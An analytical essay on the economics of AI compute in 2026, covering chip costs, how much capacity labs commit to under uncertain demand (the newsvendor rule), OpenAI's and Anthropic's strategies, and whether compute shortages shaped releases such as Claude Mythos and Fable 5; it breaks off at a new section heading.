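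DeepMind's compute also costs Google more than its accounts show. If a TPU costs Google $0.90 an hour and a customer would pay $1.50 for it, Google loses $1.50 in rent for every hour DeepMind uses the chip. The true advantage of owning the chip is therefore smaller when outside demand is strong.

Google's low cost per TPU did not help it once it needed more chips than it had. It is paying SpaceX $4.53 per H100e-hour, more than four times DeepMind's estimated cost. The Next Web reports that Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses.

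TPUs can also lower the price of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI saved about 30% on its compute fleet because of the competitive threat from TPUs, before it had deployed any. If that discount applied to the whole cost of Nvidia capacity, the TPU's 39% saving would shrink to about 13% for a customer with OpenAI's bargaining power. The 30% estimate is hard to check because OpenAI's contracts are private.

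### Does Trainium save money?

Anthropic's other main source of non-Nvidia compute is Amazon's Trainium2. A gigawatt of these chips provides 754,000 H100e, compared with 1.21 million for a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200. To match the GB200's cost per unit of arithmetic, a gigawatt of Trainium2 would have to cost 38% less, or $5.3 billion a year instead of $8.5 billion. The building, network and power would still cost $3.4 billion, so Amazon would have to provide the servers for $1.9 billion, 63% less than Nvidia servers cost. This may be possible, given Nvidia's margin, but it would leave Amazon little profit.

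Trainium2 compares better with the H100. It does about 10% more arithmetic per gigawatt, so even a modest discount could make it cheaper. A lab that could not get enough Blackwells might reasonably have chosen Trainium2 over the H100. Anthropic has disclosed the minimum it must spend with Amazon but not a price per chip, so outsiders cannot tell which comparison is closer to its actual choice.

Labs may also accept a higher price to get chips sooner. A commenter on the *Musings* essay pointed out that OpenAI had to approve the Abilene site in 2024, when a gigawatt of TPUs probably wasn't available. They argued that a twofold difference in compute could matter less than a year's delay. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026 when it rented from SpaceX at a premium.

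### Cost per chip and cost per token

A low price per chip does not help much if the lab uses the chip poorly. ActuIA, an AI news site, points out that SpaceX charges for reserved capacity rather than hours of use. Anthropic's $5.27 is therefore its cost per hour of use only if every chip is always in use.

Even busy chips rarely reach their maximum speed. Engineers measure how close they get with model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. ActuIA describes an internal memo in which xAI's president called the company's utilisation of 11% "embarrassingly low". The site puts the normal range for training large models at 35% to 45%, and ByteDance has reported 55% on a cluster of 12,288 GPUs.

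At $5.27 an hour and 11% utilisation, a lab would pay about $48 for the amount of arithmetic the chip could do in an hour at full speed. At 40% utilisation, it would pay about $13. Anthropic could therefore do 3.6 times as much training as xAI did on the same chips. This difference is bigger than the one between Google's price and Anthropic's.

For inference, what matters is the cost of producing tokens:

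cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour / millions of tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a chip rented at Anthropic's price of $5.27 an hour produces 4 million tokens an hour, and one rented at Google's price of $11.46 produces 10 million. A million tokens cost $1.32 on the first chip and $1.15 on the second. The chip at Google's price costs less per token if it produces more than about 2.2 times as many tokens an hour as the chip at Anthropic's price.

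Memory often determines how many tokens a chip can produce. To generate each token, the chips have to read the parts of the model they need, plus stored information about the conversation so far. Large models run best when all of this fits in the memory of a group of chips connected by very fast links, because communication between groups is slower. According to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute*, a group of 256 TPUv7s has 49 terabytes of memory, a rack of GB200s or GB300s has 14 to 20, a Trainium2 Ultra server has 6, and an older eight-chip Nvidia server has at most 1.44. A very large model could therefore be slow and expensive to run on the oldest hardware even at a low hourly price, though that hardware may be the cheapest option for a small model.

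Labs can reduce costs by matching each job to the right chip. Forlini reports that Anthropic's software for distributing work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build". The hourly price of a TPU or Trainium doesn't include this engineering cost, and a lab without such software might save nothing by renting the cheaper chip.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its cost per token. The closest public measure is revenue per dollar of compute, which also depends on a lab's prices and how much of its compute goes to research. In 2025, OpenAI earned about $0.80 for every dollar it spent on compute, and Anthropic earned about $0.66, despite its apparently cheaper gigawatts. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.07 of revenue per dollar. Rental prices were rising and Anthropic had just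 started renting from SpaceX at a premium, so cheaper chips are unlikely to explain much of that threefold increase. Anthropic was earning far more from each chip and probably using a smaller share of its compute for research.

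## How much should a lab commit to before it knows its demand?

A lab that orders a data centre now will start using it in a year or two, so it has to guess how much compute its customers will want by then. If it orders too much, it pays for idle chips. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that a lab that has ordered too little can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere.

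Anthropic has committed far more money to its suppliers than its customers have committed to it. Kahn reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market research firm, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue by September 30. That is about 1.5% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has committed to spend.

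### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but a seller who runs out loses sales.

Let Cu be the profit lost on each missing unit, Co the loss on each surplus unit, and F(q) the probability that demand will be no higher than q. If the seller already has q units, one more will earn Cu if demand is higher than q and lose Co if it is not. The extra unit is worth buying as long as its expected gain is larger than its expected loss:

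(1 − F(q)) · Cu > F(q) · Co

The seller should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.07 for every dollar it spent on compute. If we ignore other costs, it loses $1.07 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short and wastes $1.00 for each dollar of surplus compute. The rule gives 1.07 / 2.07, or about 52%, so Anthropic should buy slightly more than its median forecast and expect to run short almost half the time.

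A lab should commit to more compute if it can resell what it doesn't need. If Anthropic could resell surplus compute for 70% of its cost, it would lose only $0.30 on each surplus unit, and the rule would give 1.07 / 1.37, or about 78%. Suppose a lab thinks its demand is equally likely to grow by any factor between two and ten. It should order enough compute for 8.2-fold growth if it can resell the surplus at that rate, about a third more than the 6.1-fold growth it should plan for without resale.

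The best amount of compute to order also depends on how much the lab earns from it, which can change quickly. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. For each case, the table shows the recommended probability of having enough compute under the rule.

| Resale price as a share of cost | At $2.07 of revenue per dollar | At $1.72 of revenue per dollar |
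|---|---|---|
| No resale | 52% | 42% |
| 50% | 68% | 59% |
| 70% | 78% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% |

These figures assume that a lab without enough compute loses the sale. If it can rent more at short notice, it loses only the extra amount it pays for that compute. Anthropic's June rate at SpaceX was 38% above the April market price for a one-year H100 rental. If a lab could always rent what it lacked at a 38% premium, Cu would be $0.38, and the rule would give only 28% if the lab couldn't resell unused compute. The lab would then do best to sign few long contracts and rent the rest as needed. But it cannot count on finding the chips, because few companies have as many to spare as SpaceX did.

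### What the rule leaves out

The $2.07 is an average across all of Anthropic's compute, including research compute, which brings in no immediate revenue. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. If Anthropic had followed the rule that quarter, it would have bought no compute and had nothing to sell the following year.

If a lab's customers want less compute than it expected, its researchers can also use the surplus chips. If that research is worth 40 cents for each dollar of compute, it has the same effect on the rule as reselling the chips at 40% of cost, and the rule's answer rises from 52% to 64%. However, extra research compute becomes less valuable as a lab adds more, so a large surplus would be worth less per chip than a small one. In a shortage, the lab may take chips from its researchers to serve customers,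 which maintains its sales but makes its later models weaker.

A customer who cannot get enough compute may also leave for good. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Turning one away could therefore cost a lab far more than the profit on today's sale. If the loss were three times that profit, the rule would give 76% even without resale.

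Chips stay useful for longer than newspapers do, so a lab that orders too much has sometimes only ordered too early. If demand is still growing, a half-empty data centre may fill up within months.

Finally, the rule maximises average profit, which is a poor guide when one bad result can bankrupt the company. Suppose a large order has a 60% chance of earning $200 billion and a 40% chance of losing $150 billion. On average it earns $60 billion, but a lab that can raise only $100 billion would have a 40% chance of failing. Such a lab should order less than the amount given by the rule, though a richer lab can order closer to it.

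### Amodei's case for caution

In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his own argument on the risk of bankruptcy. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

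To prepare for that much demand, Anthropic would need compute costing $1 trillion a year. It would have to order this compute well in advance and pay for perhaps five years of it, or $5 trillion in total. Amodei said that if revenue was then only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if growth arrived a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough to meet demand if tenfold growth continued.

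We can test his examples by assuming that revenue keeps growing after the contracts begin. The shortfall in the table is the compute bill minus revenue, added up until revenue reaches $1 trillion a year. It excludes all other costs.

| Revenue growth | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Time to reach $1 trillion | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, from a level 20% below forecast | $800 billion | 5 weeks | $10 billion |
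| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | 10 months | $395 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | 12 months | $610 billion |

The $800 billion example is dangerous only if growth stops, in which case the lab would lose $200 billion a year until the contracts ended. The other two examples support Amodei's argument. Even after its IPO, Anthropic had only about $248 billion, and it had far less in February. A lab could be right about long-run demand and still run out of money within the year. The actual shortfall would probably be smaller, because capacity arrives in instalments and the lab could delay some of its later orders.

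Dwarkesh Patel objected that this caution did not fit Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei thought AI would probably match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and that AI this capable would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was much more confident about the technology than about how fast customers would adopt it. Large companies need legal and security approval before they use a new product, and a new drug needs clinical trials no matter who discovers it. Revenue in the trillions could follow immediately or take another year or two, and he would not completely rule out five years.

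Patel also pointed out that a rival might buy $1 trillion of compute a year while Anthropic bought $300 billion. Amodei accepted that the rival would gain something, but thought it might go bankrupt before the advantage paid off. Who is right depends on how quickly extra compute leads to better models and more sales, and on how long investors will cover the losses.

Amodei argues persuasively against ordering $1 trillion of compute a year. His argument applies much less to whether Anthropic should have ordered 20% or 50% more than it did, because a moderate surplus would not have bankrupted a company that could still raise tens of billions of dollars.

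### OpenAI's memo to investors

In early April, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz reported that OpenAI put Anthropic's caution down to a failure to foresee "how fast demand would arrive" rather than to discipline. OpenAI also claimed that its lead in compute was growing.

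OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and was planning for 30 by 2030. A source told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 gigawatts would come from, which would still leave it several gigawatts short of 30. The table compares the memo with later outside figures for Anthropic. The figures after 2025 are plans or forecasts.

| End of year | OpenAI, from its memo | Anthropic, from OpenAI's memo | Anthropic, later outside figures |
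|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 2 GW |
| 2026 | Not given | 3–4 GW | 5 GW |
| 2027 | Not given | 7–8 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | Not given | Over 30 GW |

The later figures for 2025 and 2030 come from 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. It pieced them together from Anthropic's deals and warns that the timing could be imprecise. The later figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the timetable in Parekh's newsletter.

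OpenAI argued that more compute allows a lab to train better models and serve them more cheaply, which attracts customers whose payments fund the next data centres. If this is right, a lab that runs short of compute loses some of its future growth as well as today's sales, and should aim well above the 52% in the example. There was some evidence at the time that demand was growing fast. Kim notes that token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, had grown 15-fold in a year.

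But OpenAI was not a neutral judge. It sent the memo after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), and both companies were considering IPOs. OpenAI also had to justify a plan that critics considered too expensive. The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI paused a UK project the same week because of energy costs. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that companies had delayed or cancelled about half of the data centres due to open in the United States. These delays and cancellations make any plan for 30 gigawatts uncertain.

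When reporters asked Anthropic about the memo, it referred them to a statement its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had made earlier that week when announcing a deal with Google and Broadcom. The deal was for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, Anthropic's largest compute commitment so far. The company was already buying much more compute, but none of this capacity would be available to its customers in 2026.

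### Demand in 2026

Anthropic grew even faster than it expected. Around the time of its confidential IPO filing in June, it told investors that annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, and it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion, and its annualised revenue reached about $65 billion by the end of July, according to Bloomberg figures in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Annualised revenue was therefore up to 30% higher than Anthropic had forecast two months earlier, and compute orders require forecasts for a year or more ahead.

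Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion by the end of October. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would have produced about $61 billion by then, so Anthropic had grown faster than the rate Amodei considered too risky to plan for.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Annualised revenue rose 23% between the end of July and the end of October. If it kept rising 23% every three months, it would reach about $210 billion by the end of 2027, roughly a fifth of the $1 trillion in Amodei's example.

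A compute shortage may have contributed to the slowdown, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because Anthropic spent about 75% more on compute than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz blames a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is close to its limit. Price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

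Meanwhile, Anthropic was signing contracts quickly. By early September, The Information had counted $517 billion worth. Anthropic also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, and signed a $35 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, according to Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda*. Broadcom told investors to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

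OpenAI also revised its spending plans, first down and then up. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, below the $1.4 trillion that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed earlier, according to BingX's *OpenAI trims 2030 compute plan to $600B, down from $1.4T*. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a July presentation puts the total for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, 43% more than the February figure. Stan warns that the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and the February one only compute, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

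OpenAI nevertheless expects to use less of its own cash than it did in May, when it projected that it would spend $305 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. By July it had reduced this to $278 billion, which Stan attributes to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI also raised its forecast for 2030 revenue from more than $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July, compared with roughly $36 billion this year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost $255 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the revenue OpenAI now expects in 2030.

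### Reselling surplus capacity

SpaceX has shown that a company with too many chips can sometimes rent them out at a profit. The company said in its IPO prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it could use its compute for its own AI products, including training Grok 5, while renting "select compute capacity" to others.

Anthropic's June rate of $3.32 per H100-equivalent hour was more than twice the $1.40 an hour that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives as the cost of owning an H100. If SpaceX's costs were similar, Co would be negative, and the newsvendor rule would set no limit on how much to buy.

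A lab should not plan on such a price, however, because resale prices depend on why it has a surplus. SpaceX had spare chips when other labs badly needed them. If a lab's own models become unpopular, its customers will probably move to rivals, which will then need more compute. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, many companies will try to rent out chips at once. If the resale price fell to 30% of cost, the rule would give 60%, compared with 78% at the more optimistic price. Prices can change quickly. SpaceX cut its price on Blackwell chips by nearly 30% in late 2026.

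OpenAI and Anthropic may need a supplier's permission to sublet chips they rent, but a right to cancel can protect them from a fall in demand in much the same way. Anthropic could cancel its original SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, so if demand fell, it would owe about $3.75 billion for chips it didn't need, at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month. That is about 8% of what it would pay over three years, equivalent to subletting the chips for 92% of their cost. SpaceX had the same right to cancel, so Anthropic also risked losing the chips when it needed them most.

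The guarantees from Broadcom and Google also shift part of the risk of a surplus onto suppliers. Anthropic still owes the same rent, but Epoch AI points out that the guarantees make the debt that finances its capacity cheaper. This makes it easier for Anthropic to order more.

### Was either lab right?

OpenAI judged 2026 demand more accurately than Anthropic did. Anthropic had too little compute under long contracts and filled the gap in the third quarter with $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%. On $17.0 billion of revenue, that four-point drop is about $680 million. Nolan attributes most of the drop to short-term compute, so this is a rough measure of what the shortage cost Anthropic that quarter. It excludes lost sales and any postponed research, which could easily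 have cost more.

The shortage contributed to Anthropic's operating loss, but so did a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Amodei also said in February that labs make profits when they underestimate demand, because they sell compute that they had meant to use for research. That fits the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. But in the third quarter, underestimating demand made it less profitable, because it had to replace the missing compute at a high price.

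By July, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, probably with less compute. If the later figures are right, OpenAI's memo underestimated how quickly Anthropic could add capacity. Extra compute may still have helped OpenAI in other ways. It has cut its prices for developers aggressively, which is easier with spare chips, and its models gained ground over the summer.

Anthropic also had relatively little money when it was ordering compute for 2026. Replacing the short-term compute with long contracts would have meant promising up to $20 billion a year. In September 2025, Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, and its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. A commitment of that size could have threatened the company in 2025, though it looks small beside the $131 billion Anthropic held by June 2026. OpenAI had raised more, so it could afford a larger mistake.

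One year of high demand cannot show whose policy was better, because a lab following the 52% rule would run short in almost half of all years even with sound forecasts. Amodei was also talking mainly about capacity for 2027, and recent growth suggests he was right not to order $1 trillion of it. He was probably too cautious about smaller increases, given how much Anthropic has since paid to catch up.

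Anthropic has now taken on much more of the risk that Amodei described. Under its current contracts, it will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Williams concludes that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $200 billion a year, two and a half times its annualised revenue in October. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered.

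## Has access to compute decided when models were released?

Access to compute has clearly affected who could use some new models and how much. There is much less evidence that it changed when models came out. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to compute, but this general warning doesn't show that any particular model was late.

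A compute shortage can affect a release in four ways. The lab may train the model later than planned, finish training on time but postpone the launch, launch to only some customers, or launch to everyone but restrict use with caps or a high price.

The table covers eight cases. The evidence is direct if the company or government responsible gave the reason itself, and indirect if outsiders have to infer it from documents or timing.

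| Case | What happened | Was compute a cause? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Subscribers on the cheaper plan waited about a week | Yes | Direct |
| Anthropic's Claude, spring 2026 | Customers had lower usage limits at peak hours | Yes | Direct |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks | Yes | Direct |
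| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Only about 50 organisations got access | Probably one of two causes | Indirect and disputed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI launched it in phases | Unknown | Timing only |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 5, 2026 | Still in training while SpaceX rented out chips | Probably not | Indirect |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | About 20 partners had access until the US government approved a wider launch | Probably not | Direct evidence of another cause |
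| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full model for months | No | Direct evidence of another cause |

Delays in training are the hardest to detect, because labs seldom announce when a training run starts or when they expect it to end. Axios' *AI's compute wars* cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A run that needed 90 days of continuous computing would take 120 days if it stopped for six hours every day. The real delay is probably smaller, since a lab can keep training on any chips its customers don't need. Selling compute that was meant for research may also have delayed later models, but outsiders can't tell which ones or by how much.

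### Anthropic's limits and outages in spring 2026

Anthropic's customers noticed the compute shortage well before the SpaceX contract. Annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*, and Claude became less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. By early April annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, 58% more than about a month earlier, and Anthropic had to ration its compute.

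Anthropic reduced the amount that subscribers could use Claude at peak hours. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also moved business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. Anthropic tested a version of its $20-a-month Pro plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups. There were also several outages. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had grown at an unprecedented rate and that "our infrastructure has been stretched to meet it, particularly at peak hours". This admission is strong, direct evidence of a shortage, because Anthropic had nothing to gain by making it.

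When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios. This suggests that OpenAI had spare chips, although a company can also raise limits without using much more compute if few of its customers reach them.

Some users also blamed the shortage for a decline in the quality of Claude Code's work that lasted more than a month. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes it had made. On March 4 it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make responses faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning. On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between steps, which made the code worse.

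Two of these changes would have saved compute, as rationing would. But the bug used up customers' limits faster than expected, so it probably increased Anthropic's compute use too. Anthropic has also said that it does not degrade its models on purpose, and it had fixed all three problems by April 20, more than two weeks before it announced any capacity from SpaceX. The decline in quality is therefore poor evidence of a shortage, unlike the peak-hour limits.

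On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and it raised its usage limits the same day. It doubled how much most paying subscribers could use Claude Code in any five-hour period, stopped lowering limits at peak hours for its Pro and Max plans, and let developers send many more requests to its Opus models. Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

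Anthropic expected to have the whole site "within the month". The site would add roughly a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Doubling a usage limit takes much less than double the compute, because most people never reach the limit. For example, if subscribers who regularly hit their limits accounted for a tenth of all usage, doubling the limits would increase total usage by at most a tenth.

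Anthropic could raise its limits so quickly because the data centre was already running. In a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk wrote that he was willing to lease it because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2". Anthropic's larger deals, with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, were mostly for capacity that would arrive too late to help its customers that spring.

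Anthropic also credited its "other recent compute deals" for the higher limits, and it raised them before all the SpaceX chips were available, so the SpaceX deal may not be the only cause. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" before the deal, and Anthropic relaxed them on the day it announced the deal. No other case links a compute contract so closely to what customers could use.

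### Why did Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos?

The main dispute about compute and release dates concerns Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than its predecessors at finding software security flaws. Fortune revealed that it existed in March 2026, after Anthropic accidentally left draft blog posts publicly accessible. In one draft, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was "very expensive" to serve. The Information quotes Anthropic as writing that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

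On April 7 Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, but only for defensive security work by members of its new programme, Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, puts the number of organisations at about 40, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Anthropic later said there were roughly 50. Anthropic said it limited access because attackers could also use the model's capabilities, and the companies that protect important software needed a head start.

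Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic was also short of chips. Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the concern about misuse but thought Anthropic probably did not have the compute to offer such a large model to everyone. His view was an informed guess, since Anthropic had not disclosed the model's size.

Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors a lack of compute had delayed Claude Mythos. According to Adepu, OpenAI believed Anthropic lacked the infrastructure to train or deploy a model of this size. Anthropic had already trained the model, since partners were using it. OpenAI could still have been right about deployment, but as Anthropic's competitor it was not a neutral judge.

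On May 7, the day after the SpaceX announcement, Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic maintained its motive was purely safety. Lee added that suspicions about that motive had grown because Claude had reliability problems and outside analysis suggested that Mythos might be less of an advance than Anthropic had implied.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and wrote that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which it and other developers "have yet to develop" (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). One week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Its safeguards block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and in most cases pass the question to the less powerful Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product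 management for research, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

If Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked compute, we would expect it to wait for more chips or a model that needs less compute, and then to limit how much people used it. If the reason was security, we would expect it to choose partners for their role in defence, wait for safeguards, and keep the unrestricted version from the public even when it had enough chips.

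| Fact | Does a compute shortage explain it? | Does security risk explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked draft made general release depend on efficiency | Yes | No |
| Anthropic launched Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations | Yes | Yes |
| It chose partners whose software many others depend on | No | Yes |
| The public release followed both the SpaceX contract and new safeguards | Yes | Yes |
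| Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview | Yes | No |
| Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners | No | Yes |
| It planned to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions until it had enough capacity | Yes | No |

The leaked draft is the best evidence that compute mattered. Anthropic wrote it before the dispute began and did not intend to publish it in that form, so it had little reason to exaggerate the cost. The draft is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety was the only motive. However, Anthropic may have changed its plans before the launch. A company can also restrict a model now for security reasons and later decide not to sell it widely because of cost.

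The model did become much cheaper for customers. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Nolan cited early estimates that Mythos Preview could cost about five times as much as the Opus model before it. If that Opus model had the same price as Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview would have cost about $25 and $125, and the price would have fallen by about 60% in two months. This fits with Anthropic having made the model more efficient, as it wrote in the draft it would have to. But outsiders can see only the price, and Anthropic may also have accepted a lower profit margin.

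The best evidence for the security explanation is that Anthropic launched two models at the same price on June 9, releasing Fable 5 to the public but giving Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. If the two cost about the same to run, a shortage of chips would not explain why Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5. OpenAI was also reportedly planning a restricted launch for a product with advanced cybersecurity skills in April. It had more compute than Anthropic, so Anthropic's shortage cannot be the only reason labs restrict such models.

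A lab whose only problem is a shortage of chips can also launch a model to everyone at a high price or with tight limits, as Anthropic did in June and could have tried in April. Opening Mythos to everyone might have made the outages worse, but a price five times that of Opus would have kept many customers away. The complete ban on public use therefore suggests that Anthropic had some other reason, possibly security or the publicity that Project Glasswing brought. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the approach would appeal to companies' chief security officers.

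Anthropic's statement of June 2 is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote, a week before Fable's launch, that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Yet it had worked on Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments and private testers for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It may have meant safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model's security skills for defence. Fable's are cruder, and Penn acknowledged that they might block some harmless requests. A sceptic could argue that the crude safeguards might have been ready earlier and that Anthropic was waiting for chips.

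Fable 5 came out 34 days after the SpaceX contract, which fits the sceptic's account. But Anthropic said that the SpaceX capacity was for Pro and Max subscribers and did not mention Mythos. Most of the chips in Colossus 1 are also older and poorly suited to a very large model. They could still have helped indirectly by running smaller models, leaving newer chips free for Fable.

Anthropic released other models despite the shortage. It launched Opus 4.7 on April 16, when customers were still complaining about outages and limits, and Opus 4.8 was publicly available by June 2. The shortage probably delayed only models that were unusually expensive to run, if it delayed any.

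In April, Anthropic most likely had a model that it considered dangerous and that it could not have served cheaply to everyone. Either problem could have been enough to prevent a general release, so more chips might not have brought the date forward. If its safeguards had been ready in April, compute would probably have affected the price and usage limits first, and the release date only if changing those was not enough.

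### The terms of Fable 5's release

Compute had a much clearer effect on the terms of the June launch. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until June 22. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that from June 23, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to put the model back into their plans. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also attributes the switch to capacity constraints.

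Subscribers lost access to the model sooner than that, for a reason unrelated to compute. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

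Fable 5 was back by mid-July, and until July 19 Anthropic let subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly limit at no extra cost. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the more expensive Max and Ultra plans and premium business seats now include Fable. Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use it, even for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

These charges at first looked like a temporary response to a shortage. They have lasted even though Anthropic has added a great deal of compute since June, which suggests that cost now matters too. A $20 subscription may not cover the cost of heavy use of such an expensive model, however many chips Anthropic has.

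### Other labs' launches

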